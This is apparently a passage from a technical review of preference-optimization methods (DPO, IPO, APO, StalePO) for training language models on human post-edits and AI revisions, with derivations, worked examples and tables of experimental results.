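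$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2).$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in which to move the weights to make each text more likely. $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. If $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, the chosen text's log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected text's by $4C$, so the margin grows even though both texts become less likely. If the two squared lengths were swapped, both texts would become more likely.

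The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how closely the two gradients align. Yuan and colleagues prove that, in simplified models, it grows as the texts share more tokens. In their experiments, the rejected text often had the larger gradient, and in that case the probabilities of both texts fall.

A consultant's replacement word is often improbable, and improbable words tend to have large gradients, so the probability of the chosen text may rise at first. As the replacement word becomes more probable, its gradient shrinks, while the draft word becomes less probable and its gradient grows. This suggests that the chosen text's probability will rise early in training and fall later. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed this kind of reversal on all four of their datasets, including AI revisions. DPO at first behaved like a loss that raises both log-ratios and later like one that lowers them.

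*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. The chosen response's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to about −25. Since +2 is positive, the chosen responses were still more likely than before training. This is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, although *ACPO* calls it that.

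### Where the probability goes

To rule out complications from long texts, Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that had gained most by then. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

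Their explanation starts from how a model scores words. It keeps a vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives a high score to tokens whose vectors line up with its current internal state. A DPO step moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors have two components, the first of which represents agreement:

| Token | Vector | Change in score after a step along "No" minus "Never" = (1, 1) |
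|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 |

The loss falls because "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains the most probability. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes the negative meaning they share, and the remaining difference points towards agreement.

An edit could have a similar side effect. When a clinician changes a note that rules out lupus to say "low suspicion for lupus", the edited note expresses more suspicion than the original, and DPO could make the model more likely to write that the patient may have lupus. This extrapolates from one-word answers, and longer texts give the model more context.

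Razin and colleagues also found harmful displacement in ordinary pairs of samples. They had two chat models each write two answers to unsafe requests and marked refusals as better than other answers. When both answers were refusals, as happened for over 70% of the requests, a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, even though they were training it only to refuse. The researchers suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowers the probability of chosen responses in test data as well as in the training pairs.

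### Whether similar wording is the cause

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the chosen text's probability falls during DPO when the edit distance between the two texts is small. This would be a problem for training on human edits. However, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict this drop on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-judged answers. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly all the sets, including those with small edit distances.

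A measure based on the model's internal states predicted displacement much better. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen response and $b$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2.$$

The probability of chosen responses fell more in sets with higher CHES scores. For two nearly identical texts of equal length, $a$ and $b$ are almost the same, so the score is close to zero. High scores often came from pairs whose rejected response was longer. Nearly all internal states in these models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response makes $b$ longer and the product of $a$ and $b$ larger.

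The formula therefore suggests that the direction of an edit matters. The score is positive if an editor only deletes text, because $b$ then contains roughly $a$ plus something extra, and negative if she only adds text. Deleting a pleasantry should carry more risk of displacement than adding the reason for a delay. Razin and colleagues did not test this on edits, and UltraFeedback contains few pairs that resemble a draft and its correction, so their results do not rule out displacement from small edits.

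Researchers have not settled what causes displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists similar pairs as the usual explanation, but notes that studies measure similarity differently. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

### Supervised terms and fixed gaps

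The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term, which makes every token of the chosen text more likely, including the shared opening, which does not affect the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further, but it meant discarding the other 95%.

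Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses the endless growth of the gap. It replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-ratios are 5 nats apart and rises if they move further apart. In the one-word example, the rejected token would fall to about 2% instead of one in a billion. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says IPO is meant to keep the trained model near the reference model, which DPO's loss does not guarantee. But IPO sets a target only for the difference between the log-ratios, so the chosen text can still become less likely. Razin and colleagues found this displacement with IPO too.

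IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, whatever the editor changed. Berger and colleagues suspect that this is a poor choice when some pairs overlap more than others, since a few changed words at the end must produce the same gap as an entirely rewritten sentence. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) varies the requirement by subtracting from the DPO margin an offset that grows with the difference in quality between the responses. An edit that fixes a serious error with one word would then need the widest gap, although a wide gap is hardest to reach in such pairs without extreme suppression.

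### A test on corrected translations

Berger and colleagues tested both remedies on real post-edits. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model without instruction training, on their 7,000 English-German and 9,290 English-Russian examples. They used IPO instead of plain DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, and a combined loss they call dCPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dCPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \Big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

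The five training conditions were SFT on the corrected texts, IPO, dCPO, SFT followed by IPO, and SFT followed by dCPO. The table gives XCOMET-XL scores computed without reference translations. The last two columns show the average log-probability per token of the corrected texts minus that of the drafts, using only the test examples in which the draft was edited.

| Condition | German score | Russian score | German gap | Russian gap |
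|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-Base before training | 94.33 | 85.50 | 0.049 | 0.161 |
| SFT | 95.63 | 95.29 | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 | 0.134 | 0.217 |
| dCPO | 95.67 | 95.55 | 0.124 | 0.240 |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 | 0.157 | 0.263 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 95.91 | 95.85 | 0.150 | 0.419 |

SFT brought the model to about the level of the human corrections. But it also made the faulty drafts more likely, although they were not in its training data, because a corrected translation keeps most of the draft's wording. In Russian, the likelihood of the drafts rose even more than that of the corrections, so the gap between them shrank.

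IPO alone had the opposite effect in German. It widened the gap between the drafts and the corrections but made both less likely. Berger and colleagues suggest that pushing down the probability of the draft also lowered that of the correction. In Russian, IPO alone also failed to teach the task. Before training, Tower-Base often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the source sentence, and a loss that only compares two translations does little to fix this.

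SFT followed by dCPO gave the best results. In German, the runs that began with SFT made the corrections more likely than before training, while the drafts stayed near or below their starting level. SFT followed by dCPO scored significantly higher than SFT alone in both languages, but only by 0.28 points in German and 0.56 in Russian. Berger and colleagues also used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop training, which may make it a biased test. On MetricX, a separate measure of translation quality, a model that began with SFT also scored best in every comparison.

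Even the best model did not fully learn the editors' preferences. After SFT and IPO, it gave the corrected text a higher average log-probability than the draft in 69.9% of the edited German test pairs, up from 57.8% before training. For Russian, SFT and dCPO raised the share from 59.5% to 68.4%.

These experiments show that keeping the drafts can improve on training with the corrections alone. They are weaker evidence about training a model on edits of its own output, because other translation systems wrote the drafts, and Tower-Base already translated German better than those systems did. They also don't show how plain DPO would have performed, because every preference loss in the study used IPO's fixed target.

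### Protecting the chosen text

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive (DPOP), leaves DPO unchanged while the chosen text is at least as likely as under the reference model. If it becomes less likely, a penalty reduces the margin. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reproduce the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_w))\big]\Big).$$

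In the earlier example, the log-probability of the consultant's email falls by 1 and that of the draft by 6, which lowers the plain DPO loss. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty cancels this gap of 5, and the loss returns to its starting value.

When Pang and colleagues tried these remedies on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback pairs, all of them did worse than plain DPO. DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% to 16.8%. Adding a supervised term gave 8.5%, DPOP gave 4.0%, and filtering by CHES gave 11.9% or 13.9%, depending on how many pairs they kept. If displacement on UltraFeedback is mostly benign, preventing it lowers the win rate and has little benefit.

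Pang and colleagues got their best result (36.7%) by using DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings and then SFT on the chosen texts of the rest. They separated the pairs by difference in rating rather than wording, so this result isn't evidence for using SFT on small edits. A one-word edit can correct a serious error, and in their data, pairs with larger rating differences even tended to be closer in meaning, as measured by an embedding model.

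D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the right treatment depends on whether the chosen text is better than what the model already writes. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) has one loss for each case. With $r = \beta\rho$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero is meant for chosen texts that are better than the model's usual output. It pushes the chosen text up and the rejected one down, and each push weakens as that text moves away from its starting probability. At the first step, both log-ratios are zero and APO-zero moves the weights in the same direction as DPO, so displacement is still possible in a real network. The push on the chosen text becomes the stronger of the two only once the rejected text has moved further from its starting probability than the chosen text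 has.

APO-down is for models whose outputs are already better than the chosen texts. It lowers the probability of both texts, and lowers that of the rejected text more. When the texts share an opening, that opening does not cancel in the first term of the loss, so APO-down makes it less likely too. This seems wrong for an edit, since the consultant presumably left the opening alone because she was content with it.

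Experiments have given contradictory results about which loss suits edits. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, APO-zero gave the best results on GPT-4-turbo's revisions and APO-down made the model worse. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found the reverse. Their annotators marked passages they disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model then rewrote those passages one at a time. Training with plain DPO on pairs of successive versions sometimes made the model's output break down completely.

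CH-Wang and colleagues then tried DPO, DPOP and both APO losses on each kind of pair. APO-down did best on validation data for every kind of revision, and plain DPO did best for pairs of independent answers. One possible reason is that they had first trained the model with SFT on the finished rewrites, so the revised texts may no longer have been better than the model's own outputs. They did not do this before training on the independent answers, so it is hard to tell how much the overlap between texts mattered.

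### Giving the changed words more weight

Another approach is to change how much each token counts. *RLHF-V* does this in a method called dense DPO, which replaces a response's log-probability with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\to\; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{changed}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The weight $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones. The extra weight matters mainly relative to shared words after the first change, since a shared opening already cancels under plain DPO. If the correction is longer than the error it replaces, $N$ is larger for the chosen text, so dividing by $N$ stops the opening from cancelling exactly and slightly lowers its probability.

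Other methods choose the weights differently. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives more weight to the tokens that differ between a rejected response and a revised winner, and adjusts those weights as the model learns. Yuan and colleagues suggest learning a mask that leaves most tokens out. They found that the gradients of two whole texts can be largely aligned even when the gradients of individual tokens are not, so concentrating on the right tokens should reduce how much training lowers the chosen text's probability. Deshmukh and colleagues go furthest, comparing only the changed tokens.

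RLHF-V tested its weighting on human corrections. Annotators fixed false statements in about 1,400 answers, mostly about images, from a model called Muffin. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. After training, human reviewers found false statements in 55.5% of the model's answers on the paper's own test, compared with 74.7% for Muffin. Part of this drop came from training on an existing set of questions about images, which lowered the share to 65.1% without any corrections.

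With plain DPO on the same corrections, the share was 57.5%. The test has 146 questions, so the weighting made a difference of three answers. On a second test with 96 questions, the difference was two answers (52.1% against 54.2%). Plain DPO did better on false statements about numbers (11.6% against 14.4%) but worse on those about positions (11.6% against 7.5%). The corrections clearly helped, but these tests are too small to show that the weighting helped too.

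## When the edited text is a poor target: partial edits and edits of an older model

An edit can improve a draft and still be a poor example for the model to imitate. Suppose the consultant corrects the date in an email but leaves "I hope this email finds you well" because she is late for a meeting. A model that imitates this partial edit will keep writing the pleasantry. A similar problem arises if the developer switches to a better model and wants to train it on last year's edits. These stale edits correct the old model's mistakes but keep most of its wording, and the new model may already write better emails.

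In both cases, SFT trains the model to produce the edited text. DPO instead learns from the difference between the edit and the draft, which may still move the model in a useful direction.

### Copying, comparing or counting

Besides SFT and DPO, Misra and colleagues describe a third way to train on a log of edits, which uses the size of each edit as a penalty. The developer trains a model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write drafts that are predicted to need little editing. This method uses the edited text only to measure its distance from the draft, so it penalizes a draft less for a wrong price that the editor corrects than for a harmless paragraph that the editor deletes.

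Their case for using DPO on edits rests on the balance equation, which ties how often users turn $y$ into $y'$, rather than the reverse, to the ideal model $\pi^*$. The same two texts can enter the log in two ways: the model drafts $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the model drafts $y'$ and the user changes it to $y$. The share of these cases in which $y'$ is the chosen text is

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid x,y')} = \sigma\big(\rho^*(y') - \rho^*(y)\big),$$

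where $\rho^*$ is the log-ratio of the ideal model to the reference model. The second step uses the balance equation. The result has the Bradley-Terry form, so DPO can in principle recover the ideal model from the log.

Suppose the model writes email A for 2% of similar requests and the better email B for 0.1%. The consultant changes A into B 60% of the time and B into A 6% of the time, so the ideal model is ten times as likely to write B as A. In the log, B is the chosen text 200 times as often as A (0.02 × 0.6 against 0.001 × 0.06). The model's odds of writing B rather than A also need to rise by a factor of 200, from 1:20 to 10:1.

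This is exact only if $\beta$ in the DPO loss is 1. Misra and colleagues omit a factor of $1/\beta$ at this step, and their experiments used $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this log would be lowest when the log-ratios were ten times as far apart as they should be.

The argument fails more seriously if the consultant never changes B back into A, because the DPO loss then has no minimum. Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies the equation, but her final text does not depend on the draft. She picks at random from a list of possible texts, with extra weight on the best one. With four possible emails and an extra weight of 0.6, she would send the best email 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Even if the model drafted the best email, she would replace it with a worse one 30% of the time. Few professionals edit this way. DPO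 may still help when the equation fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### What more edits can and cannot fix

Misra and colleagues also assume that a single edit turns any draft into the best possible text with probability at least $\gamma$, which is high for a thorough editor and close to zero for someone who makes partial edits. They measure the distance between two models by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the models give to any set of texts. If the drafting model is at distance $D$ from the ideal, the edited texts are at most $(1-\gamma)D$ from it. With $D = 0.5$, that limit is 0.1 for $\gamma = 0.8$ and 0.45 for $\gamma = 0.1$.

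SFT learns to write like the edited texts, so the model stays at this remaining distance from the ideal model however many edits the developer collects. With enough edits, DPO is guaranteed to get as close to the ideal model as the developer likes, provided that the balance equation holds and the log covers the kinds of text the trained model might write. But the number of edits needed grows steeply with the largest margin that training can produce. Allowing a margin of 5 instead of 2 requires about 250 times as many edits, and training on pairs with a one-sided verdict keeps increasing the margin.

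The guarantee for the cost method requires that the reference model already writes good responses now and then, and that edit costs are simple to predict. It does not require the balance equation. Misra and colleagues left this method untested because it was hard to implement. All three guarantees are upper limits on the error, so they suggest which method will suit a given log but don't prove that it will do better.

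### Thorough and hurried editors in simulation

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on summary and email tasks adapted from PRELUDE. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and Qwen 3 32B edited them in the role of the user. The source texts came from four domains, each with its own hidden list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" or brevity. A strong editor applied the whole list to every draft, while a weak editor applied a random part of it each time.

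After training, a strong editor corrected each model's drafts for 200 new requests. The table shows the average edit cost, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced divided by the length of the draft, so it can exceed 1 if the editor adds a lot of text. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
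|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results on summaries fit the theory about SFT well. SFT on thorough edits nearly halved the cost, while SFT on partial edits hardly changed it. With the weak editor, DPO had a lower cost than SFT (0.83 against 0.93), but the SFT figure had a standard deviation of 0.19. When Misra and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B edit the test drafts instead, the cost was 0.77 for SFT and 0.78 for DPO. The summaries are therefore weak evidence that DPO works better than SFT on partial edits. The emails are stronger evidence, because DPO beat SFT with both kinds of training edit and both test editors.

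With thorough edits of summaries, DPO did worse than no training (1.08 against 0.95, where lower is better). This may be because models trained with DPO, with or without an added SFT loss, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit. Before scoring them, Misra and colleagues cut off every method's outputs where they began repeating a stretch of 200 characters, but this does not restore what the model should have written instead.

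The way they chose the training settings may also have hurt the results. They picked the settings that made 200 held-out edits most probable, which favors models that imitate the edits. If the editor is weak, the held-out edits are partial too, so those settings may not necessarily produce the drafts that need the least correction.

Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss gave by far the best summaries, but with the weak editor's emails it did no better than no training. The method in the last row of the table keeps the separately trained models and chooses among them after deployment. For each new request, it picks the model with the lowest edit cost so far, adjusted to favour models it has tried less often. Neither combination's edit cost was more than about 0.16 above that of the best method in any column, compared with 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO.

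The simulated weak editor's edits are easier for DPO to learn from than many real users' edits would be. The simulated editor skips preferences at random, so over thousands of edits it corrects every kind of fault many times. A real consultant may overlook the same kind of fault, such as an outdated price, every time.

### Editing the next draft

Partial edits matter less if users go on to edit the updated model's drafts, because they can then fix what they left before. In Misra and colleagues' analysis of SFT, if $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the model starts at a distance of 0.5 from the ideal, one round of edits and training reduces the distance to 0.4, and five rounds reduce it to about 0.16, ignoring errors from limited data.

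Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, study the same situation with DPO. They measure an edit by $\alpha$, the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If the user values a draft at 4 points, the edited text at 7 and the best possible text at 10, then $\alpha$ is 0.5. They prove that the average gap in value between the model's drafts and the best possible text has an upper limit proportional to $1/\alpha$. Edits that are half as thorough therefore double this limit, but the model can still learn from them.

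In their experiments, the current model wrote each draft, an expert model improved it, and DPO updated the current model after every batch of pairs, typically 64. In one version, the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary, and the summaries still kept improving. In another, the expert's best attempt was used as the chosen text even when it failed to improve the draft. The summaries kept improving even as the share of these mislabelled pairs rose above 35%.

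The expert was a language model, and Tucker and colleagues measured most of the progress by that same model's preferences, so its edits always moved the text towards what was being measured. A group of consultants with different tastes would edit less consistently. The experiments also depend on new edits after every model update, which most developers don't have.

### When the chosen text is worse than the model

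When people edited an older model's outputs, the chosen text may be worse than what the current model would write unaided. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can still improve a model in this situation. They took a public set of AI-judged pairs and removed every answer written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Then they trained the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before this training. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the score to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly to 64.5.

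In a larger experiment, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a model with 3 billion parameters to answers from one with 1.5 billion. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about as much as with the original Tülu 3 pairs, whose chosen answers GPT-4o had selected from the outputs of much stronger models. The gains grew with the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. If that also applies to edits, small improvements to already good drafts may teach a model little.

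In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally produced about six bold headings per answer. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. SFT on the chosen answers reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned that more headings were better, and the pairs included no case in which the answer with more headings was rejected.

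Edits could have the same effect. Suppose the old model's emails were 300 words long, users cut them to 200, and the new model already writes 150. SFT on the edits would make the new model's emails longer, while DPO would probably make them shorter, perhaps too short to be useful. Geng and colleagues trained only on separately written answers, but they suggest light human edits of weak outputs as a future source of pairs.

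### Old corrections for a new translator

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's translation team, tests stale edits directly. The team had many post-edits of translations by earlier systems and wanted to use them to improve GPT-OSS 120B, a newer and generally better model. They call edits stale if the edited text is often better than the new model's output in a few respects, such as style, but worse in most others.

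The edits kept much of the old system's wording. Across 24,220 English-Hindi segments, the post-edit's average translation edit rate was 0.426 against the old output and 0.517 against the new model's output. The post-edit was closer to the old output in 55.3% of segments and closer to the new one in 23.7%. Part of this gap could come from differences in style between the two systems, but one would expect such a gap when editors correct a text instead of translating from scratch.

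In each preference pair, the post-edit is the chosen text and the old system's output is the rejected one. The new model wrote neither. Dhaipule and colleagues therefore add the new model's own translation $y_b$, sampled before training, and use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StalePO}} = \sigma(\tilde r_w) - \sigma(\tilde r_w - \tilde r_l) + \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_b)), \qquad \tilde r(y) = \beta\,[\rho(y) + \alpha K(y)].$$

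The first two terms have the form of APO-down, which pushes both texts down. At the first step they push down only the old output, and they start to push down the post-edit once a gap has opened between the two.

The term with $\lambda$ is an anchor that penalizes drops in the log-probability of the model's own translation. A drop from −40 to −43 adds $3\lambda$ to the loss, and a rise adds nothing.

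$K(y)$ sums the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token probabilities and the trained model's over every position in a text. A log-ratio shows only that a word has lost probability, but $K$ also depends on where that probability went. Including it discourages the model from concentrating the lost probability on a few other words.

The Hindi training data had about 24,000 segments. Dhaipule and colleagues used another model, Kimi K2.5, to select edits that made formal language more conversational, turned passive sentences into active ones or tidied punctuation. The Turkish data had 10,000 segments, which were not filtered this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged 5,000 test translations per language on seven checks, including style, fluency, accuracy and terminology. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of Hindi translations that passed each check.

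| Training method | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| DPO with the token-level term | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| APO-down | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| APO-down with the anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
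| StalePO, judged by translators | +13.8 | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 |

No part of the loss helped much alone, but the downward push and the anchor together gave half of the full gain. Without the anchor, the other two parts together barely changed the results. The anchor is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and Dhaipule and colleagues suggest that without it the model drifts away from its original outputs instead of making targeted corrections.

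In Turkish, StalePO raised the share of translations that passed every check by 4.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.2. No translators checked the Turkish results. The gain might be smaller than in Hindi because the Turkish edits were not filtered for faults the new model still had, but there was also less Turkish data and the model was better at Turkish to begin with. The Hindi gain comes from edits that were filtered this way, so a developer who trains on a whole archive should expect less. Amazon does not disclose the pass rates themselves, so we can't tell what share of the failing translations the training fixed.

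The fall in accuracy seems similar to the extra headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. The style guide calls for everyday words, often English ones in Hindi script, in place of formal words derived from Sanskrit. According to the translators, most of the lost accuracy came from minor cases of text left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. The model had apparently learned to use simple, English-like wording and sometimes overused it.

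It is less clear why plain DPO gained nothing here but helped Geng and colleagues. Their pairs contrasted whole answers from a better and a worse model, whereas a post-edit shares much of its wording with the draft. The models, training settings and tests also differed, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

Old edits can also be good targets. The English-German post-edits that Berger and colleagues used corrected a system from 2020 or earlier, yet they scored higher than translations by the newer Tower-Base. A developer can check whether old edits are still good targets by having people compare a sample of them with the current model's answers to the same requests. If the edits are better overall, imitating them makes sense. Dhaipule and colleagues advise against their own method in that case because it makes good edits less likely. If the new model is already better in every respect,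 there is nothing to gain from the old pairs.

### Why edited references reward imitation

Developers often test a translation system by comparing its output with a reference translation, and saved post-edits are a convenient source of references. This favors models that write like the edited texts. BLEU, a common score, counts the word sequences an output shares with the reference. On the Hindi test, SFT raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, but the share of translations passing every check rose by only 1.8 points. StalePO had the largest gain on the checks, even though it lowered BLEU to 36.4.

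In one case, StalePO's model wrote the English word "enter" in Hindi script, as the style guide required, and lost points because the post-edit used a formal Hindi word. StalePO also had the lowest score on COMET, a neural metric.

Translators compared StalePO's output only with the original model's, so the evidence that it beats SFT comes from the AI judge. The gap is large, though, at 13 points.

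Popović, Arčan and Lommel raised this kind of problem in 2016, when they asked in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation* whether evaluators need to consider which system a post-edit came from. Berger and colleagues found that preference training lowered word-matching scores without any visible loss of quality, so they relied on neural scores instead.

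In the experiments by Misra and colleagues, the user edits each trained model's own draft, so the edit cost does not depend on how closely the draft resembles an old edit. With human editors, the developer would have to pay for new edits every time they compared two models, which is the expense that reusing old edits was supposed to avoid.

### Fresh revisions by a model

AI revisions are easy to keep up to date. When a developer releases a new model, an AI reviser can rewrite thousands of its drafts within hours, so the rejected texts contain the new model's own faults. The chosen texts keep the new model's wording wherever the reviser doesn't change it.

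But a fresh revision can still be a poor target, because the reviser may lack facts or rewrite too much. If a developer keeps the same reviser for several generations of models, even fresh revisions may eventually be worse than the new model's drafts.

A developer could use old human edits to work out what users usually correct, such as vague delivery dates, and tell the reviser to look for the same faults in the new model's drafts. This would pass on the users' general preferences without the old model's wording. But a reviser with a list of common faults may "correct" drafts that don't have them.

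## Experiments that give each source the same number of pairs

No published experiment appears to have collected equal numbers of production edits, crowd comparisons and AI self-corrections for the same prompts, then trained a model with DPO on each. Yang and colleagues came close in the onPanda study by having people post-edit and rank answers to the same prompts, but they have not yet trained models on the results. Other experiments compare two of the three sources or use a stand-in for one of them.

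Comparing ready-made datasets is a poor substitute for a matched-volume experiment. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained models on five public DPO datasets with identical settings. A Llama model's average score on 14 tests rose from 50.1 to 51.4 with UltraFeedback, which has AI ratings, and to 50.4 with HelpSteer, which has human ratings. But HelpSteer is smaller and has different prompts, 35% of which an AI judge rated as average or worse. The difference in scores could therefore come from the raters, the prompts or the number of pairs. Matching the datasets' size would at least rule out the number of pairs.

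### AI revisions against AI-judged pairs

In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared revising answers with judging them on the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They made four sets of pairs for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the first set, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), Llama wrote a draft and GPT-4-turbo revised it. For the second, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The third used other models' answers and the AI ratings already in UltraFeedback. For the fourth, Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo answered the prompt from scratch, and its answer always counted as better than Llama's.

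| Set | Pairs | Writer of the chosen text | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revisions (CLAIR) | 29,000 | GPT-4-turbo, from Llama's draft | 43% | 1,108 |
| AI-judged, Llama's own answers | 32,000 | Llama | 39% | 1,258 |
| AI-judged, other models' answers | 29,000 | Various models | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | 29,000 | GPT-4-turbo, from scratch | 24% | 1,607 |

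The numbers of pairs differ slightly because the researchers discarded badly formatted replies and revisions that changed the length too much. The judge and the reviser had the same criteria (clarity, correctness and engagement). The researchers also told GPT-4-turbo to copy everything that needed no correction, but its revisions still differed from the drafts by over 1,000 characters on average.

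D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 passes over each set and tested it after every pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. The table shows the change in points for the first two sets. "Best" is the highest of the 18 results and "mean" is their average. The AlpacaEval column gives the average for the two models that did best on MixEval-Hard.

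| Pairs and loss | June, best | June, mean | August, best | August, mean | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revisions, APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 | +5.08 |
| AI-judged, APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 | +5.51 |
| AI revisions, DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 | +2.65 |
| AI-judged, DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 | +4.98 |
| AI revisions, APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | −6.30 |
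| AI-judged, APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 | +7.63 |

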